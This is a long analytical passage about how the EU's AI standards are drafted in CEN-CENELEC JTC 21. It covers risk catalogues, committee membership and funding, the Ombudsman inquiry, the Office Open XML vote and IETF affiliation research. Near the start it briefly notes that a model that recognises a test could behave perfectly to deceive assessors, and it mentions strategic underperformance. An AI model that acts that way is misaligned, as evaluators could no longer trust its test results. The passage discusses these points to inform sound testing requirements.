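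Two assessors could repeat this test and compare their results, which is one of the things the Commission looks for in a draft. They could still disagree about which conditions "may change in use", and the developer would have a reason to keep that list short. The committee would also argue about the arbitrary figure of 200 and about how many failures are too many.

The clause would work less well against deception, because a model that recognises a test could behave perfectly in all 200 cases. The catalogue proposes examining the model's internal computations, since an honest model and a very skilful deceiver may behave alike, but this measure is experimental. Gipiškis and colleagues also regard false reassurance as one of the greatest difficulties in assessing risk. In a poster about the catalogue, they warn that providers may wrongly conclude from current techniques that they have evaluated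 the risk sufficiently.

The scopes also differ, since the Lab wrote mainly about general-purpose models and the Commission has asked JTC 21 for standards on high-risk systems. Many entries apply to both, but a drafter would have to show that a given hazard matters for a high-risk system such as software that ranks job applicants.

### PLOT4ai

There is better evidence of PLOT4ai's use in JTC 21. Isabel Barberá, a privacy engineer and AI adviser in the Netherlands, built this public library of threats to help developers find the risks in their own systems. The first version dates from 2022 and had 86 threats, after three years of research (Barberá, 2025, *PLOT4AI 2.0*). The expanded version has 138, according to a blog post (*PLOT4AI*, 2025). Developers can work through the threats as a deck of digital cards, an idea that draws on LINDDUN GO, a similar method for privacy threats.

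In May 2024 ETUC reported, in a newsletter about the committee's work, that Working Group 2 was using PLOT4ai to fill its draft Risk Catalogue. This is stronger evidence than a project's own claim, but it isn't fully independent, since the newsletter invites readers to submit material. The group later set aside the catalogue, which was an annex, so PLOT4ai may have informed the experts' thinking without contributing text to any standard.

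PLOT4ai did not need a large following for this. ecosyste.ms' *Practical Library Of Threats 4 Artificial Intelligence*, a listing of the project's code, shows that 33 people had bookmarked it on GitHub. A committee with an annex to fill mainly needs a well-organised list, whereas SPDX and MCP became hard to ignore after they had gained many users.

The listing also gives PLOT4ai's licence, which requires anyone who adapts the text to credit the source and publish the result on the same terms. CEN and CENELEC would therefore need Barberá's permission to copy an entry into a standard they sell. They could reuse the ideas freely, because copyright protects only the wording. The Lab's waiver would let them copy its text without asking permission.

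The two lists also differ in emphasis. PLOT4ai has eight categories, including privacy, bias, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and accountability. None is devoted to deception or loss of control, although individual threats may touch on them. A privacy engineer and an alignment researcher will list different hazards, so what goes into a draft depends partly on who already has a list ready.

JTC 21 has had at least one other project of this kind, a technical report titled "Check List for AI Risks Management", which is listed in a data sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Because a technical report sets no requirements, it could more easily include hazards that have no accepted remedy.

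### Berkeley, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute

Some researchers add advice to existing standards. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), Barrett, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley adapt two general documents, NIST's AI risk framework and ISO/IEC 23894, for developers of general-purpose models. A company that uses either document can apply the profile immediately, though no national body has voted on it.

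The Lab also cites the Berkeley group's earlier papers in at least three entries. One suggests restricting a model's web access during training. The others recommend retesting whenever a model grows and using cheap benchmarks to decide when to bring in a red team.

SaferAI has taken part in JTC 21 through national delegations. In April 2024 it also held a workshop in Brussels with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, on the planned code of practice for general-purpose AI. More than 50 people came, including several who worked in JTC 21. ETUC reports that several civil society groups wanted the code to set numerical limits on acceptable risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $95,000 for SaferAI in 2024, as general support rather than funding specifically for standards work.

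The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, mainly explains the standards process to others. It runs the website that hosts the guide by Pouget and colleagues, and its EU policy researcher, Tekla Emborg, updated the guide with Holtman in 2025. The guide helps outsiders learn how to take part, but it doesn't mention the institute having a seat in JTC 21 or drafting any text.

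The NGOs that ETUC named in May 2024 as partners or liaisons of JTC 21 included Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and 5Rights, which works for children, but none was devoted to the risks of advanced AI. Holtman and SaferAI's staff instead took part through national bodies, so their access depends on organizations that must also listen to companies.

### Style, delay and hidden authorship

Few researchers have practice in writing for a standards committee. Their papers explain why a result is new and how far to trust it, but a standard needs wording that a company can follow and an assessor can check. Standards also have a fixed vocabulary that outsiders don't expect. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that some international standards use "hazard" for what their paper calls a "risk source". They have no strong preference between the terms, but a draft that used both could leave a company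 unsure whether it had one duty or two. Holtman's style guide exists because of problems like this.

A careful entry can also go out of date before the working group reviews it. According to the catalogue's entry on weapons, the AI systems of 2024 did not significantly help malicious actors make them, though they showed early signs of doing so. Anything offered to Working Group 2 in spring 2024 would have been around two years old by the time the group planned to return to the Risk Catalogue, so a claim like this would need checking against newer models. The waiver lets the experts correct the text without asking its authors.

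Confidentiality makes it hard to establish who wrote what. Anyone can check the Lab's catalogue and its date, the published grant figures, and ETUC's reports on PLOT4ai, the style guide and SaferAI's attendance. The Lab describes its entries as text that "can be directly inserted" into standards, but this is an aim. For now, the only evidence of whether a committee has inserted any of them comes from people who cannot publish the working drafts.

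Once a draft standard reaches public enquiry, outsiders can partly check whether the catalogue influenced it by comparing the two. Matching sentences would be better evidence than matching definitions, which would prove little because the Lab took its main ones from the AI Act and ISO. The Lab's wording has been public since October 2024, so drafters could have drawn on it. The catalogue could also have influenced a draft with no matching sentences, since an expert who had read the entry on strategic underperformance could have argued for a stricter test in different words.

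## Who sits on the AI standards committees and who pays them

Confidentiality makes it hard to trace a clause to its author and hides who the author works for. A campaign group counted a corporate majority among committee members in January 2025, but the committee's own questionnaire later that year apparently showed that companies were in the minority.

### The LinkedIn count

The finding of a corporate majority comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*. The group searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and found most of the names on people's own profiles. It added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and a few more from pages such as conference biographies. It then sorted the resulting 143 names by the interest each person represented.

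| Group | People | Share of 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others, with no breakdown | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 78 people from corporations and consultancies combined, or 55 per cent. The 29 others may include public officials and staff of the national bodies, but the article doesn't describe them.

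More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one person on the committee, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each. The article names nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it does not name every company represented.

The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it had a reason to look for this result, but it published its method and admitted that it could not confirm every person's membership. It saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online. That is doubtful, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21, while a civil servant gains little from it. The sample may therefore contain too many consultants, and there is a corporate majority only if they are included.

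The group's list of 143 experts is also incomplete, since the Commission told the group that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered. If there were exactly 200, including everyone on the list, 57 would be missing. The corporate share would be 39 per cent (78 of 200) if none of those 57 worked for a corporation or consultancy, and 68 per cent (135 of 200) if all of them did. The count is good evidence that companies have a large presence, but it doesn't show whether they have a majority.

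The European Commission also acknowledged, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* of 8 January 2025, that industry "still represents the majority of participants", although it had no official figures. It added that civil society experts were clearly more numerous than in the work on other product safety laws.

The numbers are firmer for national committees, because a few national bodies publish their membership. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch AI committees, including 30 of 52 on the Dutch one. Civil society held 4 per cent of the places on the French committee and two of 89 on the British one. These lists cover only three countries, but they matter because each national committee decides how its country votes in JTC 21.

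There is little comparable data for ISO and IEC. The most recent breakdown the group could find was a 2004 study of ISO, in which industry and consultants together made up half of the participants and NGOs 3 per cent. That study predates SC 42, so it is weak evidence of who writes AI standards now.

### The committee's own questionnaire

On 14 March 2025, JTC 21's Inclusiveness task group sent out a questionnaire on the make-up of the working groups, covering nationality, gender and the interests people represented. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

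The Commission gave no percentages and no response rate, and the results are on the same closed platform as the membership list. Without a response rate, readers can't tell how much of the membership the results cover. If 80 of 200 experts had replied, for example, and 45 of those 80 were non-corporate, that would be 56 per cent of the replies, but the results would reveal little about the other 120 experts.

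The word "independents" may explain why the two results differ. A self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire could reasonably tick that box, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory counted all consultants as corporate. If its 24 consultants were counted as non-corporate instead, the corporate share of the 143 people would fall from 55 per cent (78 people) to 38 per cent (54 people). Reclassifying only seven consultants would leave 71 corporate members, one short of a majority.

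This is only one possible reconciliation, and it assumes that all 29 people for whom the group gave no breakdown are non-corporate. If they all worked for trade associations, the non-corporate side would have 60 people, or 42 per cent, even counting every consultant. The two results could also differ because different people answered, or because the membership changed in the months between them. A trade union confederation leads the task group, so civil society experts may have been more willing to answer its questions. Nobody outside the committee can test these explanations without the data.

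Consultants are also hard to classify. A consultant may be a self-employed specialist in bias testing who pays their own train fare, or a partner in a firm that advises large AI providers. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people in JTC 21, and consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. Ernst & Young has also assessed draft standards in other fields for the Commission.

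Contributors from open communities are just as hard to classify. Rob van der Veer worked for a Dutch software firm, was appointed by the Dutch national body and brought in text from OWASP's volunteers. A count that gives each person one label leaves out two of those facts, so neither result can show how many JTC 21 experts come from open volunteer communities, or how many joined because they worry about misaligned AI.

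### What a headcount leaves out

Many people on a committee's list do little of its work. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Five writers would make up only 2.5 per cent of a register of 200 people, so knowing whether companies held 40 or 60 per cent of the places would not tell us who the writers were.

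Neither the LinkedIn search nor the published summary of the questionnaire covers who attends meetings, who drafts the text or how senior the members are. One JTC 21 expert recalled meetings where they were the only European in the room, which a list of members would not show. Meeting minutes would be better evidence because they record who attended, but they are confidential too.

A headcount can also understate a small group's influence. Civil society and independent experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were very active in the working groups and were improving the protection of fundamental rights. They have an interest in saying so, but Annex III organisations hold leadership posts, which supports their claim to some extent. A convenor who runs every meeting probably affects a text more than several members who seldom attend.

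### Who pays for the work

Employers usually pay for company experts' time, travel and fees. These are small sums for a large company, which can hope in return for a standard that fits what it already does.

The EU pays for part of the other side. The European Commission gives the average yearly grants to the four Annex III organisations:

| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly grant |
|---|---|---|
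| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The grants total about €4.2 million a year and cover all of these organisations' standards work, not only AI. If one specialist costs €100,000 a year including travel, ETUC's grant would pay for fewer than four people to represent Europe's workers in every field that has standards. The largest grant goes to an organisation that represents businesses. Its experts could count as industry or as a publicly funded counterweight to large companies, which is another reason to be careful with the percentages.

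Some funding also goes to individuals. The Commission funds StandICT.eu, which helps experts cover the cost of standards work, and it funds grants for recruiting outside experts from civil society, universities and small firms. Private donors provide a little more, as they did for the AI Standards Lab. Experts with none of this support work unpaid. They may be the most independent members of a working group, but they are also the most likely to leave when a draft takes two years longer than planned.

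The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standardisation regulation found that EU grants mostly offset the costs of the Annex III organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory says the funding is often insufficient and is small compared with what large technology companies can spend. Both could be right, because a grant can cover the meetings an organisation attends and still leave it unable to attend others.

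### Barriers that money does not remove

Newcomers also lose time. An expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents had taken nine months, by which time a group can have finished a draft. The same expert met people who had worked on standards for twenty years and knew the rules by heart. That experience gives them small advantages that add up, such as knowing when a committee can still change a clause.

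Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC in standards work, described collecting all the feedback from its members while taking part in the meetings as full-time work. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, pointed out that the Annex III organisations have no automatic place in ISO and IEC. Even with one, they would need twice the resources to follow both levels. Some JTC 21 texts start in SC 42, so a trade unionist or consumer advocate may never have seen the first draft.

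According to the Commission's evaluation, the Annex III organisations think that fragmented participation in the national bodies weakens them in Europe. An argument that ANEC wins in a working group may fail in the vote if few national committees have a consumer representative to support it.

These gaps are more serious for AI standards because the standards deal with fundamental rights. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards as proof of compliance with fundamental rights. A committee that sets limits on chemicals in toys mainly needs chemists, but JTC 21 also needs people who understand discrimination law or the position of workers monitored by software. Few of those people have had reason to learn how standards bodies work.

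BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes that EU law should list subjects that standards may not decide, such as ethical values and the definition of fundamental rights. If legislators settled those questions, it would matter less who sat in JTC 21. But in AI, those questions would be hard to separate from technical ones. Deciding how many errors a recruitment tool may make is both a technical task and a judgement about fairness, and the AI Act has already left much of it to the people drafting the standards.

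### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its findings to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It asked that the Commission publish the experts' affiliations and ensure that consultants disclose their clients. It also asked for public access to the committees' minutes and working documents, and for a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry, case 1974/2025/MIK, on 26 September.

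The European Ombudsman's opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained 13 questions and a request to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations. The Commission had written in a January 2025 letter that it was "not responsible for the content" that the standards bodies produce, or for how they produce it. In her letter, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the *James Elliott* judgment.

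In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. It said it had no official statistics on how many members represented each kind of interest, and referred to the questionnaire.

The Commission refused to release the minutes on the ground that it did not hold them. It explained in a January 2025 letter that the minutes, with the names of those present, go onto the committee's platform after each meeting. It also told the Ombudsman that five officials in the responsible unit can open JTC 21's folders, so they could presumably read the minutes there. The refusal therefore depends on a distinction between holding a document and being able to read it on someone else's platform. No judge has ruled on that distinction, because the group did not ask the Commission to reconsider its refusal, which it had to do before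 going to court.

### The Commission's case for the present system

The European Commission's reasons for keeping the documents secret have changed somewhat. In January 2025 it cited personal data and copyright, and noted that anyone interested could see the documents as a participant by registering with a national body. A year later it relied mainly on the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and on its view that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law.

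The commercial argument is plausible for drafts, because someone who can read a nearly final text for free has less reason to buy the finished standard. It is much weaker for a list of employers, since people don't buy a standard to find out who wrote it. Protecting personal data is a better reason not to name individuals, but the committee could still publish the number of experts from each company or sector.

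Corporate Europe Observatory had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own policy advisory groups, known as expert groups. The Commission replied that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applied to JTC 21, that rule would exclude employees of AI providers and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a good argument against copying all the rules, but a person can disclose an employer or a client and still take part. The Commission's only response on publishing the composition of the groups was that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

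It also defended industry's prominence. Turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes specialists, many of whom work for companies. Companies are also the main users of harmonised standards, because they need a presumption of conformity. A standard written without them could easily require a test that no developer can run.

That is a strong case for including company engineers on the committees, and the standards system's critics at Corporate Europe Observatory do not deny that technical knowledge is useful. But it does not establish how many engineers there should be, or justify withholding their employers' names from the public. The people an AI system may harm have as much at stake as the companies, but they are not users of the standard in the Commission's sense. OWASP's AI Exchange also draws heavily on security vendors and consultancies, but OWASP publishes many of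 its contributors' employers, so outsiders can see the imbalance and allow for it.

### The outcome

By April 2026 Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was satisfied on several points but not on transparency. In a letter of 30 April, she asked for a meeting before 16 June to find out what legal means the Commission had to require more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for their documents.

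The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, issued her decision on 25 November. She found no maladministration, reasoning that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that the standards go through a meaningful review of their substance before the Commission approves them, and that the Commission was working to increase the participation of civil society. She still made her suggestions on transparency. Her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

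The finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether JTC 21's membership was balanced. The Ombudsman also cannot order the Commission to follow her suggestions.

The Commission has one tool that needs no new law. Its standardisation request requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have enabled small firms and civil society to take part effectively. The Commission could ask them to include the questionnaire's percentages and response rate, as well as attendance by type of employer, and could then publish those figures. This would not identify anyone or disclose any draft text, and it would settle most of the dispute over the 24 consultants.

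## How companies gain weight in an open process

A company can capture a standard, meaning control its content at the expense of the people it should serve, without a majority on the committee. This is possible because only a few members write the text and the working groups decide by consensus. Accounts from inside JTC 21 describe the methods well but offer little proof of the results, and many come from anonymous interviews by Corporate Europe Observatory. ISO's votes on Office Open XML in 2007 and 2008 are better documented, as is the IETF's work.

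### Methods reported in JTC 21

A company with offices in several European countries can join the national standards body in each of them. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company might send its best people to Germany and France "and then echo everywhere" to settle a point before the European meeting began. Camille Dornier, formerly of the consumer organisation BEUC, recalled an expert defending a comment made by an expert from another country who worked for the same company.

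An anonymous expert gave a more extreme example, in which people from seven countries raised their hands to say much the same thing and turned out to have the same line manager. Outsiders can't check this story, but Dornier described a milder version on the record. The method suits a working group that takes no votes, where participants hear only a speaker's name and country and can mistake one employer's opinion for agreement among seven countries.

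Some company employees also lead national delegations. Microsoft staff regularly head those of Germany, the UK and Ireland, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee agreed, so Microsoft does not control these countries' votes. But an anonymous JTC 21 expert thought delegates could still exert influence through how they present that position, for example by supporting a proposal half-heartedly or asking an awkward question at the right moment. Microsoft also co-hosted JTC 21's February 2024 plenary with the Irish national body at its Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the Turin plenary that November.

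In a country where a company has no office, it may pay a consultant to sit on the national committee. This claim comes entirely from unnamed sources, and the investigation does not identify any consultant and client who had such an arrangement. The claim is plausible because consultants do not have to reveal their clients publicly, but that also makes it impossible to say how common the practice is.

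The evidence that companies gain influence by supplying first drafts is better. Shrishak said work often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, which favours anyone who already has an internal policy to submit. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. OWASP also took this opportunity when it offered JTC 21 text from its AI Exchange, so supplying a first draft is not capture in itself. But outsiders can compare the Exchange with the finished standard, which they cannot do with a company's internal policy.

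International standards can also serve as first drafts of European ones. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in autumn 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts, according to the committee's dashboard. The dashboard listed editors for seven of those ISO/IEC texts, and six of the editors represented companies. Marta Janczarski of Microsoft edited ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, and then became JTC 21's editor for the corresponding European project.

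The argument over whether Europe could simply adopt 42001 delayed the quality management standard by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large technology companies wanted the delay because they preferred to keep the work at ISO. They gave no proof, and there was a real disagreement to resolve. Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, said on the record that 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes while the AI Act deals with products. The experts eventually went through the text line by line. Whatever the motive, a delay like this is harder on unpaid members, who have to find the time and the train fare, than on employees whose companies pay them for the extra year.

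Hallensleben also said that many stakeholders prefer standards based on best practice to "enforceable requirements". An anonymous expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21 claimed that industry lobbying had often kept ISO/IEC texts to recommendations because requirements cost companies money. If a requirement says a provider "shall test" a stop button, an assessor can ask for the results, whereas a record of a short meeting may be enough to meet a recommendation that the provider "should consider testing" it.

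Soft wording in an international standard may come from lobbying, but it may also come from the need to suit countries with very different laws. In Europe, the AI Act discourages soft wording, because a recommendation cannot support a presumption of conformity. Companies that want the presumption therefore need some firm requirements, though they may still want those requirements to be easy to meet.

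### The vote on Office Open XML

Office Open XML is the format in which Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint save documents. ISO and IEC had already approved a rival, the OpenDocument Format, and their approval made OpenDocument attractive to governments that wanted to buy software based on formal standards. In December 2006 the industry association Ecma submitted Microsoft's specification, which was about 6,000 pages long, to JTC 1's fast track.

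National bodies from 104 countries could vote on DIS 29500, including 41 that participated in JTC 1, according to ISO (2008). The draft had to pass both of ISO's usual tests, and abstentions did not count in either. It failed both in the first ballot, and Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500* reproduces the percentages.

| Test | Threshold | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in favour, participating countries | At least 66.7% | 53% (17 of 32) | 75% |
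| Votes against, all countries | At most 25% | 26% (18 of 69) | 14% |

One country switching from no to yes would have met the second test, leaving 17 of 69 votes against. The first test required 22 of 32 votes in favor, so the text was five switches short of approval. Persuading seven participating countries to abstain instead of voting no would also have worked, because 17 of 25 votes would have been enough.

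Eleven countries became participating members of JTC 1 shortly before the ballot. Computerworld's *Critics* lists them as Côte d'Ivoire, Cyprus, Ecuador, Jamaica, Lebanon, Malta, Pakistan, Trinidad and Tobago, Turkey, Uruguay and Venezuela. They could have voted as observers, but their votes would not have counted towards the two-thirds majority. Nine of them voted yes, Ecuador voted no, and Trinidad and Tobago abstained. Without the eleven, 8 of 22 participating countries, or 36 per cent, would have been in favour. Their votes raised support by 17 percentage points, but the text still failed.

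The national bodies had sent in 3,500 comments, which covered just over 1,000 separate issues once duplicates were removed. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to deal with them. They discussed the issues that countries considered most important and voted on the rest without discussing them individually. Countries then had 30 days to change their original votes, and enough did for the text to pass.

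ISO's announcement gives only percentages for March. If 32 participating countries again voted yes or no, 75 per cent means 24 in favour, a net gain of seven since September. The late arrivals may not have decided this result. If they voted as they had in September, the count without them was 15 of 22 in favour, or 68 per cent, which is just enough to pass. Venezuela, one of the late arrivals, may have changed its vote, since it later appealed against the approval. Established members that switched, such as the Czech Republic and Norway, probably mattered most.

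Pressure inside some national bodies was more troubling than the late upgrades. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee offered partner companies marketing support if they joined the national committee and voted yes. Microsoft admitted this and said the employee had broken company policy. More than 20 companies joined just before the vote. The Swedish body cancelled the result, but only because one company had voted more than once. In Norway, the national body's management changed the country's vote from no to yes against the wishes of most of its committee.

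Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against OOXML. The ISO and IEC boards that oversee technical work had to choose between dropping each appeal and setting up a conciliation panel, according to *Detailed IEC Voting Results on OOXML Appeals*. Quality Digest reported that none of the four appeals won the two-thirds support it needed. ISO and IEC published the standard in November 2008.

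### Was it a voter registration drive?

Tom Robertson of Microsoft defended the recruitment at the time. He argued that standards bodies were full of an "old guard" that needed rejuvenating, and he compared the company's efforts to a voter registration drive. His argument has some merit, since Malta and Jamaica use office software too, and a committee that only long-standing members can influence is hardly open.

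The opponents also had commercial interests. Google (2007) welcomed the failed ballot in a post that promoted the OpenDocument Format, which it had built into its online documents. IBM and Sun also backed that format. Some supporters had no software to sell. NIST (2008) was one of the 11 members of the American committee who voted yes in its final vote, while four voted no. *More thoughts on last weeks BRM*, a Microsoft blog post, says most people its author spoke to in Geneva agreed the changes had improved the text.

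The failure of many new members to vote on later work is harder to defend. The same eleven countries had joined SC 34, JTC 1's subcommittee for document formats, as participants. A ballot there was valid only if more than half of the participants responded, which meant at least 20 of the 38. *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34* (Updegrove, 2007) shows from the secretariat's weekly memos that only seven had answered one current ballot by 30 September 2007. The secretariat warned repeatedly that work would "grind to a halt". In a follow-up, *Name'n and Shame'n Where the Credit is Due*, Updegrove found that eight of the eleven had not voted in a later ballot. Seven of those eight had voted yes to Microsoft's format, and the other had abstained.

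Updegrove is a lawyer whose firm represented OASIS, where the rival format originated. Rick Jelliffe, an expert in SC 34, replied in the comments that many earlier arrivals were just as idle. Of 21 countries that had joined since mid-2006, he found 11 with no record of voting on any other draft, and those 11 had split evenly over Microsoft's format. Another commenter calculated that two of the three stalled ballots would have failed under the old membership anyway. So the committee had a wider problem with members who cared about only one vote, and Microsoft's campaign probably made it worse.

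The defence therefore justifies the right to join, but not offering marketing support in return for a particular vote. People who run a voter registration drive may hope for a certain result, but they should not offer voters anything in return for their votes.

The same tactic would be harder to repeat in JTC 21, where the group of European countries that vote is almost fixed and more populous countries have more weight. A company could still fill a national committee just before an important vote. SC 42 is more exposed because countries around the world can join as participants, each with one vote. However, the adoption process that ISO and IEC introduced in October 2026 has no meeting to negotiate amendments, so a text that failed its ballot could not be rescued as Office Open XML was.

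### Pay and sponsorship in open communities

Companies can gain influence in the IETF, which has no national votes, by paying the salaries that regular participants need. *Two decades of IETF affiliations*, by Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, traced 73,764 people and 6,940 organisations from 2001 to 2023. The range of organisations grew at first, then levelled off or even shrank for meeting attendance and for authorship of finished documents. Participation shifted from North American organisations towards European and Asian ones. In the slides for the study, Castro sums up the recent trend as "Less people/activity, same concentration". Open entry has evidently not been enough to spread the work more widely. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, an earlier study by McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, found that Huawei and Google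 were gaining influence among authors.

Doty (2021) points out in *Analyzing IETF data changing affiliations* that individuals may have considerable latitude and bring their own views, so an employer's share of authors does not show that it dictates what they write. Doty had just moved from the University of California to a digital rights group, presumably with the same views. Employers have more control over which problems receive attention, because they decide whose time to pay for. If five companies each pay an engineer to work on faster video and nobody pays for work on privacy, the video specification will probably be finished first, even if all five engineers care about privacy.

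Sponsors also pay for meetings and staff. Cisco, for example, hosted the IETF's July 2026 meeting in Vienna, and companies fund OWASP's AI Exchange and the foundation that houses MCP. This support gives them no formal say over technical decisions, but a community that comes to depend on a sponsor may avoid work that might offend it. Such self-restraint is hard to measure because it leaves little trace.

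A company can also hire the person who maintains a specification. This often helps the project, because someone who worked on it at weekends can now do so full time. But the new employer can later move that person to other work, or expect the specification to suit its product. Small communities are especially vulnerable. OWASP's part in JTC 21 at first depended entirely on Rob van der Veer, and a job offer to one such person could unintentionally end a group's influence. WHATWG's browser makers had more direct power, since they could decide what to build.

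### Commercial stakes and slower consensus

Companies supplied roughly half of the IETF's participants in 1993 and more than 80 per cent by 2001. To measure how this affected the IETF's work, the economist Timothy Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts that its working groups received between 1993 and 2003 (*Standard Setting Committees*, 2010). For each group he calculated a "suit-to-beard ratio", the share of email domains on its mailing list that belonged to commercial or network organisations.

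Comparing commercial groups with academic ones would not be enough, because the commercial groups might have had harder technical problems. Simcoe therefore used a second kind of IETF document as a control. The IETF publishes some documents for information or experiment without endorsing them as standards. They go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but companies have much less reason to fight over them. In simplified form, his model is:

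days to consensus = a × S + b × C + t × (S × C) + other factors

S is 1 for a standard and 0 for a document without endorsement, and C is the commercial share in percentage points. b captures anything that slows both kinds of document in commercial groups, such as technical difficulty. t captures the extra delay only for standards, which Simcoe attributes to conflict over who gains from them.

Simcoe estimated that each percentage-point rise in the commercial share added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. The share rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies 234 extra days, or nearly eight months, for a typical standard. That is a large effect, since standards took 774 days on average, but its exact size is less certain. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, the estimate fell to 5.4 days per point, or about five months in all. When he allowed for the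 possibility that authors moved disputed drafts off the standards track, it rose to 12.3 days per point, or about a year in all.

Drafts with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer in the main model, though this result was weaker in some other versions. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to trade. A company can give way on one standard in return for support on another, or license a patent, while a university researcher may work on only one or two standards.

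These delays do not prove capture. Companies often fought each other, as Microsoft and AOL did over instant messaging, and the study does not measure whose text won or whether users were worse off. Some delay is useful because it gives people time to improve a design. In Simcoe's theory, a committee waits too long only when participants gain privately from having their own technology chosen and cannot easily compensate the losers.

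*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) models a dispute over a standard as a war of attrition, which ends when one side gives up. Waiting can help select the better proposal if people with good proposals hold out longer, but sometimes an immediate random choice would do better. An unpaid expert, however, may abandon a good clause because they cannot afford another year of meetings. The paper also considers letting a neutral party break the deadlock. The European Commission could partly fill that role in JTC 21, but only where a draft falls short of the law.

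### Safeguards that JTC 21 could use

The IETF limits the power of any one employer over its leadership. A nominating committee chooses the people who oversee the working groups, and its ten voting members are drawn at random from eligible volunteers. No more than two may have the same main employer. If one company employed 40 per cent of the volunteers, a simple draw would give it four seats on average, but the limit would allow it at most two. BTW Media's *Humans not companies until employers pay the time* cites such limits as a sign that the IETF recognises employers' influence despite treating participants as individuals.

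The limit does not apply to working groups, so a company can still send 20 engineers to one. JTC 21 would benefit most from a similar rule for its editors and convenors, and for the small groups that took over the delayed drafts in October 2025. A company with two people in a group of six has far more influence than one with four in a register of 200. But the rule would have to cover consultants' clients, or a company could get round it by hiring a consultant.

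Judging objections by their content would deal with the echo that Shrishak described. Under Pete Resnick's guidance for IETF chairs, an argument made by seven people is still one argument. JTC 21's convenors could work this way now, because their groups do not vote and the formal definition of consensus already requires participants to reconcile conflicting arguments. The weak point is that the convenor, who decides whether the group has answered an objection, also has an employer. Employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA have convened groups in SC 42, for example. At the IETF, anyone can read the discussion and appeal against a chair's decision, whereas JTC 21's minutes are confidential. The rule also does not prevent delay. The slowdown that Simcoe measured happened under rough consensus, and a well-paid team can keep raising new objections that each deserve an answer.

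Disclosure would be the easiest improvement. The IETF's affiliation data was good enough for Zhang and colleagues to measure concentration over two decades, though it is far from perfect because people type in their own affiliations. A workshop report by the IAB, the IETF's architecture board, describes inconsistent spelling and the difficulty of tracking mergers and subsidiaries. The IETF's *Internet-Draft and RFC statistics* lists 107 authors, or 4.5 per cent, under "unknown" and includes an affiliation called "A. Liu", which looks like a person's name.

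CEN and CENELEC could make affiliations clearer with a fixed list of employers and a field for consultants' clients. If experts also named their employers and clients when they spoke, the others would notice at once that seven of them worked for the same company. This would require a change in practice but would not reveal any draft text. Some experts already disclose their affiliations. At the start of *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the law professor Marion Ho-Dac notes that she is a volunteer on the French AI committee.

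The EU's 2022 rule reserves the main decisions on requested standards for national bodies. It covers JTC 21, but it changes more at ETSI, where companies are members in their own right. The Commission left ETSI out of the AI Act request, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. In CEN and CENELEC, national bodies already cast the votes, and companies influence them through the national committees that decide how to vote. The rule doesn't reduce the influence of a company with staff on five of those committees. Ho-Dac notes that if a member state or the European Parliament objects to a finished standard, the dispute can reach the EU courts.

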